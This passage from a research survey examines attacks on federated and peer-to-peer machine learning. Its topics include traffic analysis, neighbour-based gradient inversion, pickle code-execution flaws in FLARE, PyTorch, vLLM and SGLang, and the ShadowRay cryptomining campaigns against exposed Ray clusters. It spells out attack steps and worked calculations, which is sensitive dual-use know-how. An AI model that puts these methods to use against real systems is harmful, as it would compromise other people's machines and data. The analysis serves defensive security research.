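The server normally has an advantage in this search because it sees each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Secure aggregation made little difference on DBPedia, but on the digit 1 it lowered the combined defences' result from 94% to 84%. The server also has to know which class to protect and have examples of it. If the attacker blocks every client that holds the class, the server has none left to pick more often.

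These experiments were simulations, and their conditions favored the attacker. The DBPedia clients that held the target category drew 60% of their data from it, so a few clients had a large effect. The attacker also received the shared model after every round. In a real phone app, a client usually receives the model only when the server picks it, which would be every sixth round for one client among 60. The attacker would probably need to control several clients to measure the change from one round to the next.

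No later study appears to have tried selective blocking on a running system. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* describes a cruder attack, in which an adversary cuts bandwidth and delays replies, and reports that this can slow training and make the model much worse. More recently, researchers used the traffic between real devices to infer what kind of model the devices were training, then slowed that traffic.

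### What encrypted traffic gives away

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets to distinguish convolutional networks (CNNs) from recurrent networks (RNNs). CNNs usually process images and RNNs usually process sequences such as sensor readings, so the type of model is also a clue to the type of data.

Researchers connected two laptops and a small Nvidia computer to a server over Wi-Fi and recorded the encrypted traffic at the access point. CNNs tended to produce rare, large bursts of traffic, while RNNs produced smaller, more regular ones. One classifier used averages and other statistics from several minutes of traffic, another used the distribution of packet sizes, and a third combined the outputs of the first two.

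The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of CNNs (or RNNs) that the attack found with the share of its CNN (or RNN) labels that were correct. A perfect score is 1. When the attack's training covered every type of model in the tests, it scored 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs. When the tests included new types, it scored about 0.91 and 0.88. It still found every CNN, but about 15% of the models it labelled as CNNs were not CNNs, and it missed about a fifth of the RNNs. The statistics alone did about as well as the combination in these harder tests. The attack worked best with recordings of about four to seven minutes.

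The attack couldn't reliably distinguish one CNN from another, so these scores don't mean that an outsider can read a model's design from its traffic. Because the CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences, the classifier may partly have recognised the size of the model or the pace of training on a particular dataset. Shuvo and colleagues assumed that each device trained one model at a time and kept a fixed hardware address, but many phones now change theirs to avoid tracking. If anybody can join the training, an attacker can get the model's design by becoming a client.

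Knowing the type of model did help the attacker slow training. Shuvo and colleagues cut the bandwidth of selected clients by two thirds of what their model needed. When the server waited for every client, slowing one more than doubled the time a CNN took to reach 90% accuracy. When it didn't wait, slowing several clients quadrupled the time. RNNs took only about 20% longer in either case. If the attacker mistook a CNN for an RNN, slowing one client had almost no effect, probably because the client still had too much bandwidth.

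### The cost of hiding traffic patterns

Clients could disguise their traffic by padding messages to a common size or sending them at random times. Shuvo and colleagues warn that this uses more bandwidth and causes delays, but they give no figures.

How much extra data padding requires depends on how much the models differ in size. At four bytes per parameter, ResNet-18's 11 million parameters take up 44 megabytes, while a recurrent network with one million parameters takes up 4 megabytes. A client training the recurrent network would have to send 11 times as much data to make its updates look like ResNet-18's. If all clients train models of similar size, padding adds little data, but the size differences it hides are also small.

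Random delays slow training a lot when the server waits for every client. If each of ten clients waits for a random time of up to a minute, the slowest takes about 55 seconds on average. Over 500 rounds, this adds more than seven and a half hours. Neither measure would stop the blocking attack, because the attacker only needs to know who is taking part. To hide participation as well, clients would have to send dummy traffic in rounds they don't join.

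### Neighbours in place of a server

Peer-to-peer training has no server for an attacker to block or take over. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adds a privacy reason for removing the server, which can see every participant's updates unless there are further safeguards. But Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argue in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that removing the server makes privacy worse, because a node's neighbours can then do much of what a server could.

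The study examined the usual method of learning without a server, in which each node averages its model with its neighbours'. Each node therefore receives its neighbours' individual models, whereas a client in federated learning receives only the average over all clients.

Each of those models mostly reflects its own node's data and that of nearby nodes. Suppose five nodes stand in a line and each averages with the nodes next to it. An update from the fifth node takes four rounds to reach the first, and by then averaging has shrunk it to 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54 of its original size. If a server averaged all five updates instead, each would have a weight of 1/5.

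Pasquini and colleagues trained image classifiers on several networks, most with 32 or 36 nodes, and ran membership inference against the attacker's neighbours. The attack worked better against the neighbours' models than against the shared model in federated learning when both had overfitted equally. Neighbours' models leaked even early in training, when the average of the nodes' models had hardly overfitted. This extra leakage disappeared once all the nodes' models had become the same. But in federated learning, Zari and colleagues found that models from late in training leaked the most.

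### Too few neighbours or too many

More connections reduce the leakage because each model mixes more people's data, but they also let the attacker see more. If he is connected to all of a victim's neighbours, he can calculate the victim's gradient. Suppose the victim averages its model, 2.0, with the attacker's, 2.6, and another neighbour's, 2.3. The attacker has received all three, so he knows that the victim starts the next round at 2.3. When the victim sends 2.1, he knows that the victim's data moved the model by −0.2. He can then invert the gradient as a server could, and Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images from a batch of 16 this way.

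An attacker who sends false models can also choose the result of the victim's average, if he waits for the others' models and sends his own last. Suppose the victim and its other neighbour now have 2.1 and 2.5, and he wants the victim's model to be 10. He sends 3 × 10 − 2.1 − 2.5 = 25.4, and the average of the three is 10. Like a malicious server, he can make the victim train a model designed to leak the victim's data, though this takes him two rounds and the server only one. He can instead keep sending the victim's own contribution back to it, which makes its model overfit to its own data and leak more.

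The known defences work less well without a server. Secure aggregation could show each node only the sum of its neighbours' models. But if an attacker controls two nodes that have the same neighbours except for the victim, it can subtract one sum from the other to get the victim's model. Nodes can also limit how much their neighbours' models change their own. This makes tampering harder, but it also keeps each model closer to its owner's data, so the model leaks more about that data.

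Noise also reduces accuracy more when a node has fewer neighbours. If a sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 clients, but 2 with a node and its four neighbours.

From these results, Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of connections protects honest nodes from a curious participant as well as federated learning does. This is plausible if the federated server is honest, or if secure aggregation prevents it from seeing individual updates. If the server is curious and sees every update, a sparse network could expose less to any one adversary.

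What an attacker can learn also depends heavily on whether he can choose his neighbours. In a grid where each node has four neighbours, no node is connected to all of another node's neighbours. An attacker who cannot change position could therefore calculate a neighbour's gradient exactly only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same model, or once all their models agree.

Without a server, nobody compares all the updates. Bouhaddi and Adi warn in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* that groups of malicious peers can reinforce each other's poisoned updates and get past individual nodes' checks.

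### A proof for a different protocol

*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but for a different method. The nodes treat training as one joint problem in which neighbours must end up with the same model, rather than averaging their models. For each connection, the two nodes keep auxiliary variables, extra numbers that push their models together.

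Neighbours exchange random starting values for these variables over an encrypted channel, then send only the changes, without encryption. An eavesdropper who does not know the starting values can work out a node's gradient only up to an unknown constant, which acts as a mask. Suppose the gradient is 5, 3 and 2 in three successive rounds, and the mask is 40. The eavesdropper works out 45, 43 and 42, so he learns that the gradient fell by 2 and then by 1, but not that it started at 5. He also learns the sum of the gradients in each connected group of honest nodes.

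Yu and colleagues measure leakage as mutual information, which is how much an adversary's observations reduce uncertainty about a node's data. They prove that their protocol never leaks more than a server-based design in which the adversary sees every client's gradient. The mask needs at least as many connections as nodes, so it can't work with a single server.

In the experiments with neural networks, images reconstructed from changes in the gradient were worse than those reconstructed from the gradients themselves. With the peer-to-peer method, the reconstructions also became much worse in later rounds, when the gradient hardly changed from one round to the next. In the main tests, 50 nodes held only two images each and trained a small network.

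The advantage can also be zero. With logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, an adversary can divide one change in the gradient by another and recover a node's single record exactly. If only one honest node is left, the sum of the honest gradients is that node's gradient.

The mask could also fail at the end of training. A large network may fit every node's data almost perfectly, leaving each node's gradient near zero. In the example, the eavesdropper would see the masked value settle at 40, revealing the mask, and could then subtract it from everything he had recorded. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that leakage is no greater than with a server, but most of the advantage would be gone. The attacks that Yu and colleagues describe don't appear to use this weakness.

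| | Pasquini and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nodes average their models with their neighbours' | Nodes solve a joint problem and exchange changes in auxiliary variables |
| Adversary | A participant who can choose his neighbours and may send false models | Cooperating nodes that follow the protocol, plus an eavesdropper on every connection |
| Role of encryption | None, since the attacker is the intended receiver | Protects only the starting values |
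| Server-based alternative | Clients see only the average, and a server may see each update | The adversary sees every client's gradient |
| Conclusion | Peer-to-peer training gives participants more power | The peer-to-peer protocol leaks no more, and often less |

The two results are compatible because they compare different protocols against different alternatives. If a server-based design uses both encryption and secure aggregation, even a curious server learns only the sum of the honest clients' gradients. An eavesdropper on Yu and colleagues' protocol learns such sums and also how each node's gradient changes, so the server-based design should leak no more, and probably less.

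Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that the training method matters more than whether there is a server. They also observe that most peer-to-peer methods use averaging. Pasquini and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to more existing methods than the theorem does.

### What it costs to encrypt every message

Yu and colleagues leave most messages unencrypted because, they argue, encrypting every message in a long training run adds too much overhead, but they don't measure that overhead. Severi and colleagues, however, describe encrypted communication as the typical set-up, and *Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol for training runs of 500 to 10,000 rounds, assumes that every client has a private and authenticated channel to the server throughout.

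A rough calculation suggests that encryption adds negligible overhead for large models on ordinary computers. TLS, the protocol that protects most websites, typically adds 22 bytes to each block of up to 16,384 bytes, so a 44-megabyte update grows by about 59 kilobytes, or 0.13%. A processor with built-in encryption instructions can encrypt roughly a gigabyte per second, so the update takes about a twentieth of a second. Encrypting one such update per round takes a total of about seven minutes over 10,000 rounds.

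The claim is more reasonable for small sensors that send very short messages. Adding 22 bytes to a 20-byte message more than doubles the traffic, and the sensor's processor may have no encryption instructions. But a sensor like that could hardly train the neural networks for which Yu and colleagues found a privacy advantage. A node with many neighbours also has to set up and maintain a secure channel to each of them, though it can reuse the channels in later rounds.

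With every channel encrypted, the eavesdropper in their comparison would learn almost nothing from either design.

### Networks that mix faster

In *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) note that Ji and colleagues contradicted Pasquini's group by finding the server-based design weaker than peer-to-peer training. Both earlier studies mainly looked at networks with fixed connections, so Touat and colleagues tested what happens when nodes change neighbours.

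In their dynamic networks, a node swaps places with a random neighbour each time it wakes up to send its model. The swapping made membership inference less successful in sparse networks, where each node had only two neighbours. It made little difference in densely connected networks, because models already mixed quickly there.

A ring of 100 nodes shows why changing neighbours can help. If each node averages with the two next to it, an update can move only one place further in each direction per round, so it takes 50 rounds to reach the opposite side. If everybody got two new random neighbours each round, the update could reach up to 3 nodes after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three, and might reach all 100 within five or six rounds. Each model would then reflect its owner's data less strongly. (The swaps in the experiments change the network more gradually than this.)

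Touat and colleagues also compared two ways of exchanging models. In standard gossip learning, a node sends its model to one random neighbour when it wakes up, and it merges and trains again whenever a model arrives. In their own version, a node stores incoming models until it wakes up, then merges them all, trains once and sends the result to every neighbour. This version leaked less even though it sent more messages. A node with five neighbours sends five models each time it wakes up instead of one, but each model reflects a better mixture of everyone's data.

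The attacker in these tests could see every node's model, and Touat and colleagues used the true membership of each record to set the attacker's threshold for classifying it as a member. The results are therefore a worst case for this type of attack. Because the attacker already saw every model, extra connections couldn't reveal anything new, so the tests measured the benefit of faster mixing but not the harm that Pasquini and colleagues found in having more neighbours.

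Changing the connections between nodes could help or hinder an attacker who sees only his neighbours' models. He connects to more victims over time, and being a victim's neighbour for two consecutive rounds can be enough to calculate its gradient. But if the network assigns neighbours at random, he can no longer choose whom to connect to. Someone has to ensure that the assignment is random, and Pasquini and colleagues warn that a malicious coordinator who chose the connections could gain as much power as a malicious server.

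## Evidence from deployed systems

Attackers who have broken into real machine-learning clusters have used simpler methods than gradient inversion or carefully biased updates. In the best-documented cases, they sent a machine a program and the machine ran it. Most public records of flaws in these systems show only that an attacker could get in. A few show that attackers have done so, and fewer still describe the damage.

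### Messages that run code

A node holds its update in memory as a program object, such as a list of numbers. To send the update, the node converts the object into a string of bytes, which the receiver converts back. Many Python programs do this with a standard tool called pickle.

A pickled message is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. An honest client's instructions might be "make a list and put 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 in it". But the instructions can also call functions on the receiving machine, so an attacker can include a call to the function that runs operating-system commands. The receiver will then run the attacker's command while it is still reading the message.

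The defences against poisoning don't stop an attack that happens while the receiver unpacks a message, because the median, the limit on update size and worker momentum are all applied to the numbers after unpacking. Secure aggregation doesn't help either, since it only hides those numbers. The attacker needs only one message, so the length of training hardly matters.

Such a flaw also removes the differences between types of adversary. A Byzantine client that can run code on the server can do whatever the server can, including reading other clients' updates and changing the model sent to them. A malicious server that can run code on a hospital's computer can probably open a scan directly instead of reconstructing it from a gradient.

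Formats such as JSON and MessagePack are safer than pickle because they contain only data, not function calls. But they support fewer kinds of objects, which is one reason developers keep using pickle.

### Three flaws in a federated learning toolkit

NVIDIA FLARE, a toolkit for federated learning, has had at least three flaws of this type. The first was in the component that handles certificates, the digital documents nodes use to prove their identity. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022), versions before 2.1.2 used pickle to transport the credentials of the authority that issues these certificates, and this could give outsiders access to the system.

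OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes a second flaw, which affects versions before 2.1.4. The flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed no account on the system. SecAlerts' *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) reports that the developers fixed it by replacing pickle with MessagePack.

NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes a newer flaw, in versions before 2.7.2, that might let an attacker run code by sending a message in the FOBS format. Its severity is slightly lower, at 8.8, because the sender needs some privileges first. An ordinary participant may well have them, so this flaw is probably more useful to a Byzantine node than to a network adversary, who could exploit the two older flaws.

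The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted no exploitation of the 2026 flaw, but it made that assessment the day after NVIDIA published the flaw, when there had been little time for anyone to exploit it or to notice an attack.

### Software that trusts its network

PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training neural networks, leaves the security of communication between nodes to whoever runs the network. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, its distributed components have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run any code with the privileges of the person who started the training.

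The developers made this choice for performance and say the components are for internal communication only. They also don't count the resulting dangers as vulnerabilities, which has led to some odd entries in the official databases:

- In June 2024, OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) reported that versions before 2.2.2 did not check which functions one node asked another to call. An attacker could call *eval*, which runs any text as a Python program. The entry was gone from the list of valid flaws by October.
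- Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* covers a similar problem in versions up to 2.4.1, which several parties dispute because the behaviour is intended. Debian, which distributes PyTorch with its operating system, calls it a "non issue". It nevertheless lists its packages of version 2.6.0 as vulnerable, with no fix.

A count of official vulnerabilities would therefore make PyTorch look safer than FLARE in this respect, although an attacker inside the network would gain much the same power through either. The two differ mainly in what their developers promised. FLARE is a toolkit for federated learning, so it has to accept messages from other organisations, while PyTorch's components were built for machines with a single owner.

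The policy also qualifies Severi and colleagues' view that encrypted communication is typical. A cluster that relies on PyTorch's own components sends its gradients unencrypted, so an intruder on its network would not have to guess from traffic patterns which nodes matter. The view may still be true of phones that report to a server.

### The same mistake in several programs

vLLM is a program for running finished language models, but when a model is spread over several machines, they exchange messages much as training nodes do. In its older engine, secondary machines listened to a primary one and unpacked its messages with pickle. An attacker who took over the primary machine could take over all the others too. He might also manage without it by redirecting traffic on the local network to a machine of his own.

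According to their text in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the developers decided not to repair the old engine because the repair would have been invasive, the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and they thought few people used it across several machines. They told the remaining users to secure their networks. The database lists 0.5.2 as the first affected version and 0.10.0 as the first safe one.

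A second flaw affected only users of Mooncake, an add-on for moving data between machines. According to *CVE-2025-32444* in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.5 unpacked messages with pickle and listened on every network interface. A machine with both an internal and a public connection would have accepted messages from either. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

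Developers spread the flaw by copying fast code from one another. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces nearly identical code through programs from Meta, NVIDIA, vLLM, SGLang and Modular. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM.

The repairs varied in quality. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, which removes the function calls. NVIDIA added an authentication code to each message to keep outsiders out. The code depends on a secret key that the machines share, so an intruder who takes over one machine can still produce valid messages. When Oligo Security published its findings, SGLang's repairs were incomplete and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had not been repaired.

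Oligo Security also found thousands of unencrypted connection points on the public internet that use the same messaging library, ZeroMQ. It identified them by the bytes the library sends when a connection opens. Those bytes can't be used to tell whether the program uses pickle or is related to AI, so the number of vulnerable machines could be much smaller. The company sells software that detects such attacks, and it gives no example of anyone using these flaws outside its own demonstrations.

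### Break-ins through Ray

The strongest evidence of real attacks comes from Ray, a framework that distributes Python programs over many machines and is popular for training. Users submit jobs for a Ray cluster to run, and according to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a remote attacker can submit them too. NVD marks the entry as disputed.

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, defended Ray's lack of authentication. It argued that Ray is designed to run the code it receives, so anyone allowed to reach the cluster can already do everything the reported flaw allows. It expected users to keep everyone else out by other means, such as a firewall. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and neglect the firewall. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer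 of security.

Many users had neither, which weakens this argument. MITRE's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign against exposed clusters from September 2023 to March 2024. The campaign began two months before the flaw was in the national database, and it hit education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations, among others. Oligo Security's researchers said that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, while Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. Both statements could be true, since a company whose free software runs on other people's machines may never hear of a break-in.

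A second campaign followed in 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe how it worked:

1. The attackers sent small jobs to addresses all over the internet. Each job told the cluster to contact a server of theirs, so the vulnerable clusters identified themselves.
2. They submitted a job that listed every working machine in the cluster and used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on each.
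3. The program looked for processors and graphics cards, took about 60% of the capacity to avoid attention, and mined cryptocurrency.
4. Every 15 minutes, the infected machines downloaded the latest version of the attackers' code.

The attackers got in through an interface open to the internet, which a single machine could also have had. Communication between nodes made the attack worse in the second step, when the attackers could spread without exploiting another flaw because the machines were built to accept work from each other.

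The main harm was stolen computing power. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an Nvidia A100, a graphics card the attackers particularly wanted, at three to four dollars an hour, so a month of stolen use is worth roughly $2,200 to $2,900. Rival groups fought over the same clusters, shutting down each other's miners and sometimes the owners' work. The attackers also searched for passwords to cloud accounts, and in the first campaign they took data from AI systems that were running.

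Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because one caption gives it as tenfold, but a rise from a few thousand to over 200,000 would be much larger. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, but they describe the attackers' commands, files and accounts in enough detail for others to check, so the break-ins are hard to doubt.

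Ray added optional token authentication, which requires users to present a secret code, in version 2.52.0 (November 2025). OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) lists versions up to 2.49.2 as affected, but a cluster running a newer version with authentication left off still accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. A separate record for this default setting, NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), was rejected, in part because it overlapped with the disputed record.

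### An exploited flaw with a different route

In August 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A patch had been available for almost nine months. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install it or stop using the software, one of the shortest deadlines the agency sets (The Next Web, *CISA orders a three-day patch*).

The CISA KEV listing of CVE-2025-62593 is the firmest official confirmation of exploitation among these cases, but the attack doesn't use messages between nodes. Anyscale's Emre Saglam (2026) describes the attack in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. It begins when a developer running Ray on a laptop visits a malicious web page or merely sees a malicious advertisement. Browsers normally stop a page from communicating freely with other addresses. The attacker gets around this by pointing his website's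 name first at his own server and then at the developer's laptop, so the browser treats the two as the same site. Ray tried to recognise and reject requests from browsers, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could disguise them. The page can then submit a job to Ray.

A laptop that trains a model alone is just as exposed if it runs Ray. The case therefore supports the claim that software for distributed computing adds points of attack even when a machine has no other nodes to communicate with. This claim is narrower than that of Supeksala and colleagues.

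### A Swedish hospital project

Concern about gradient inversion has stopped at least one real project, although no such attack on it is known. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients would return to hospital after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information. It considered an attack difficult but thought one provider might be able to reconstruct the other's private information. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended.

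With only two providers, each can work out the other's update from the shared model. Suppose they have equal weight in the average, the first sends 1.7 for some parameter, and the new shared model has 1.8. The first provider can calculate that the second sent 2 × 1.8 − 1.7 = 1.9, and it can do the same for every other parameter. Secure aggregation would hide the updates from a server but not from the two providers, since each can subtract its own contribution. Preventing this would require noise or more participants.

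Valadi and colleagues present the case as a warning that poorly understood risks can end useful projects. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have an interest in regulators being less cautious. Their experiments can't show that the authority was wrong, because they tested image models and the project used tables of patient data. Networks for tabular data often begin with a fully connected layer, the type that leaks most. It isn't clear from their account whether this project's model did.

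They add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable. Federated learning is increasingly seen as a responsible way to share data, provided that someone assesses the particular risks. A project like this one would therefore need an audit of its own model and messages, which is more useful than a general verdict on federated learning.

The authority also asked whether patient data could leak, whereas a record of incidents shows only leaks that have already happened. A hospital has to answer the authority's question before any leak occurs.

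### Training with strangers

Organisers of open training networks can't follow PyTorch's advice to keep untrusted machines off the network, because the participants' own machines are untrusted. They can restrict who joins, as in the volunteer run that used a list of approved nodes. *Covenant-72B* let peers come and go freely, so its organisers had to assume that any message might be hostile.

Some newer systems limit what a message can contain. In decentralised GRPO, for example, nodes send each other only written answers. Blagoev and colleagues, two of whom work at the decentralised-training company Gensyn, cite a variant already in practical use, SAPO, whose participants may run different models.

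Text is also much smaller than a gradient. Each round of Blagoev and colleagues' experiments produced 384 answers of at most 1,024 tokens each. At about four bytes per token, the answers from all the nodes together take up at most 1.6 megabytes. A gradient for their 1.5-billion-parameter model would take up 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 2,000 times as much.

A node can read plain text without running anything, which avoids the problem with pickle. On coding tasks, however, a node usually scores a program by running it to test whether it works, which means executing a stranger's code. An attacker could submit a program that passes the tests and also copies the node's files. The node therefore has to run each answer in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to anything valuable. Blagoev and colleagues' attacks target what the models learn and don't include this one.

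Those attacks were also experiments. The team itself ran both the honest and the malicious nodes, on fast graphics cards with fast connections. The attacks show that the training method is vulnerable, but not how often anyone attacks a public network or whether its operators would notice.

Trusted hardware could help with some of this. It runs a program in a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and it can prove to other nodes which program is running, which is called attestation. An organiser could use attestation to require every node to run the approved training code. However, attestation does not show that the code is safe. If the approved code unpacks messages with pickle, an attacker's message can still take control of a node that has proved it is running that code.

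### Why so few attacks are public

None of the incidents above involved a reconstructed record, a membership test or a poisoned update. The attackers of Ray mostly needed a cluster that somebody had left open. Research has a very different emphasis. For their survey of federated learning security, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues screened 2,002 papers on attacks, defences and frameworks and kept 217.

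One reason may be that the attacks in those papers are rare in practice. A criminal who can run code on a node can sell its computing power immediately and read its files directly, while gradient inversion takes more skill and yields less.

But such attacks would also be much harder to notice. Cryptocurrency miners use a lot of processor time and leave files behind, and outsiders can scan the internet for open clusters. An honest-but-curious server only stores and studies messages it was supposed to receive, so the clients see nothing unusual. A backdoor may never be triggered, and if it is, the result may look like an ordinary error. Security companies found most of these cases, but they cannot see into a hospital network that is closed to the outside.

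The lack of reported attacks is therefore only limited evidence that none have occurred. If each attack had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public, there would be a 36% chance that twenty attacks all went unreported, but less than a 1% chance that a hundred did. The chance of discovery could be far lower for attacks by a passive server, so even hundreds of them might go unreported.

The record is more informative about software. It shows that attackers look for exposed clusters and use the connections between machines to spread, and that a warning in the documentation doesn't stop people from putting a cluster on the internet. The length of time a vulnerable machine stayed reachable mattered in these cases, and some Ray users' machines stayed vulnerable and reachable long after a fix was available. There is no evidence that the number of training rounds mattered in any of them.
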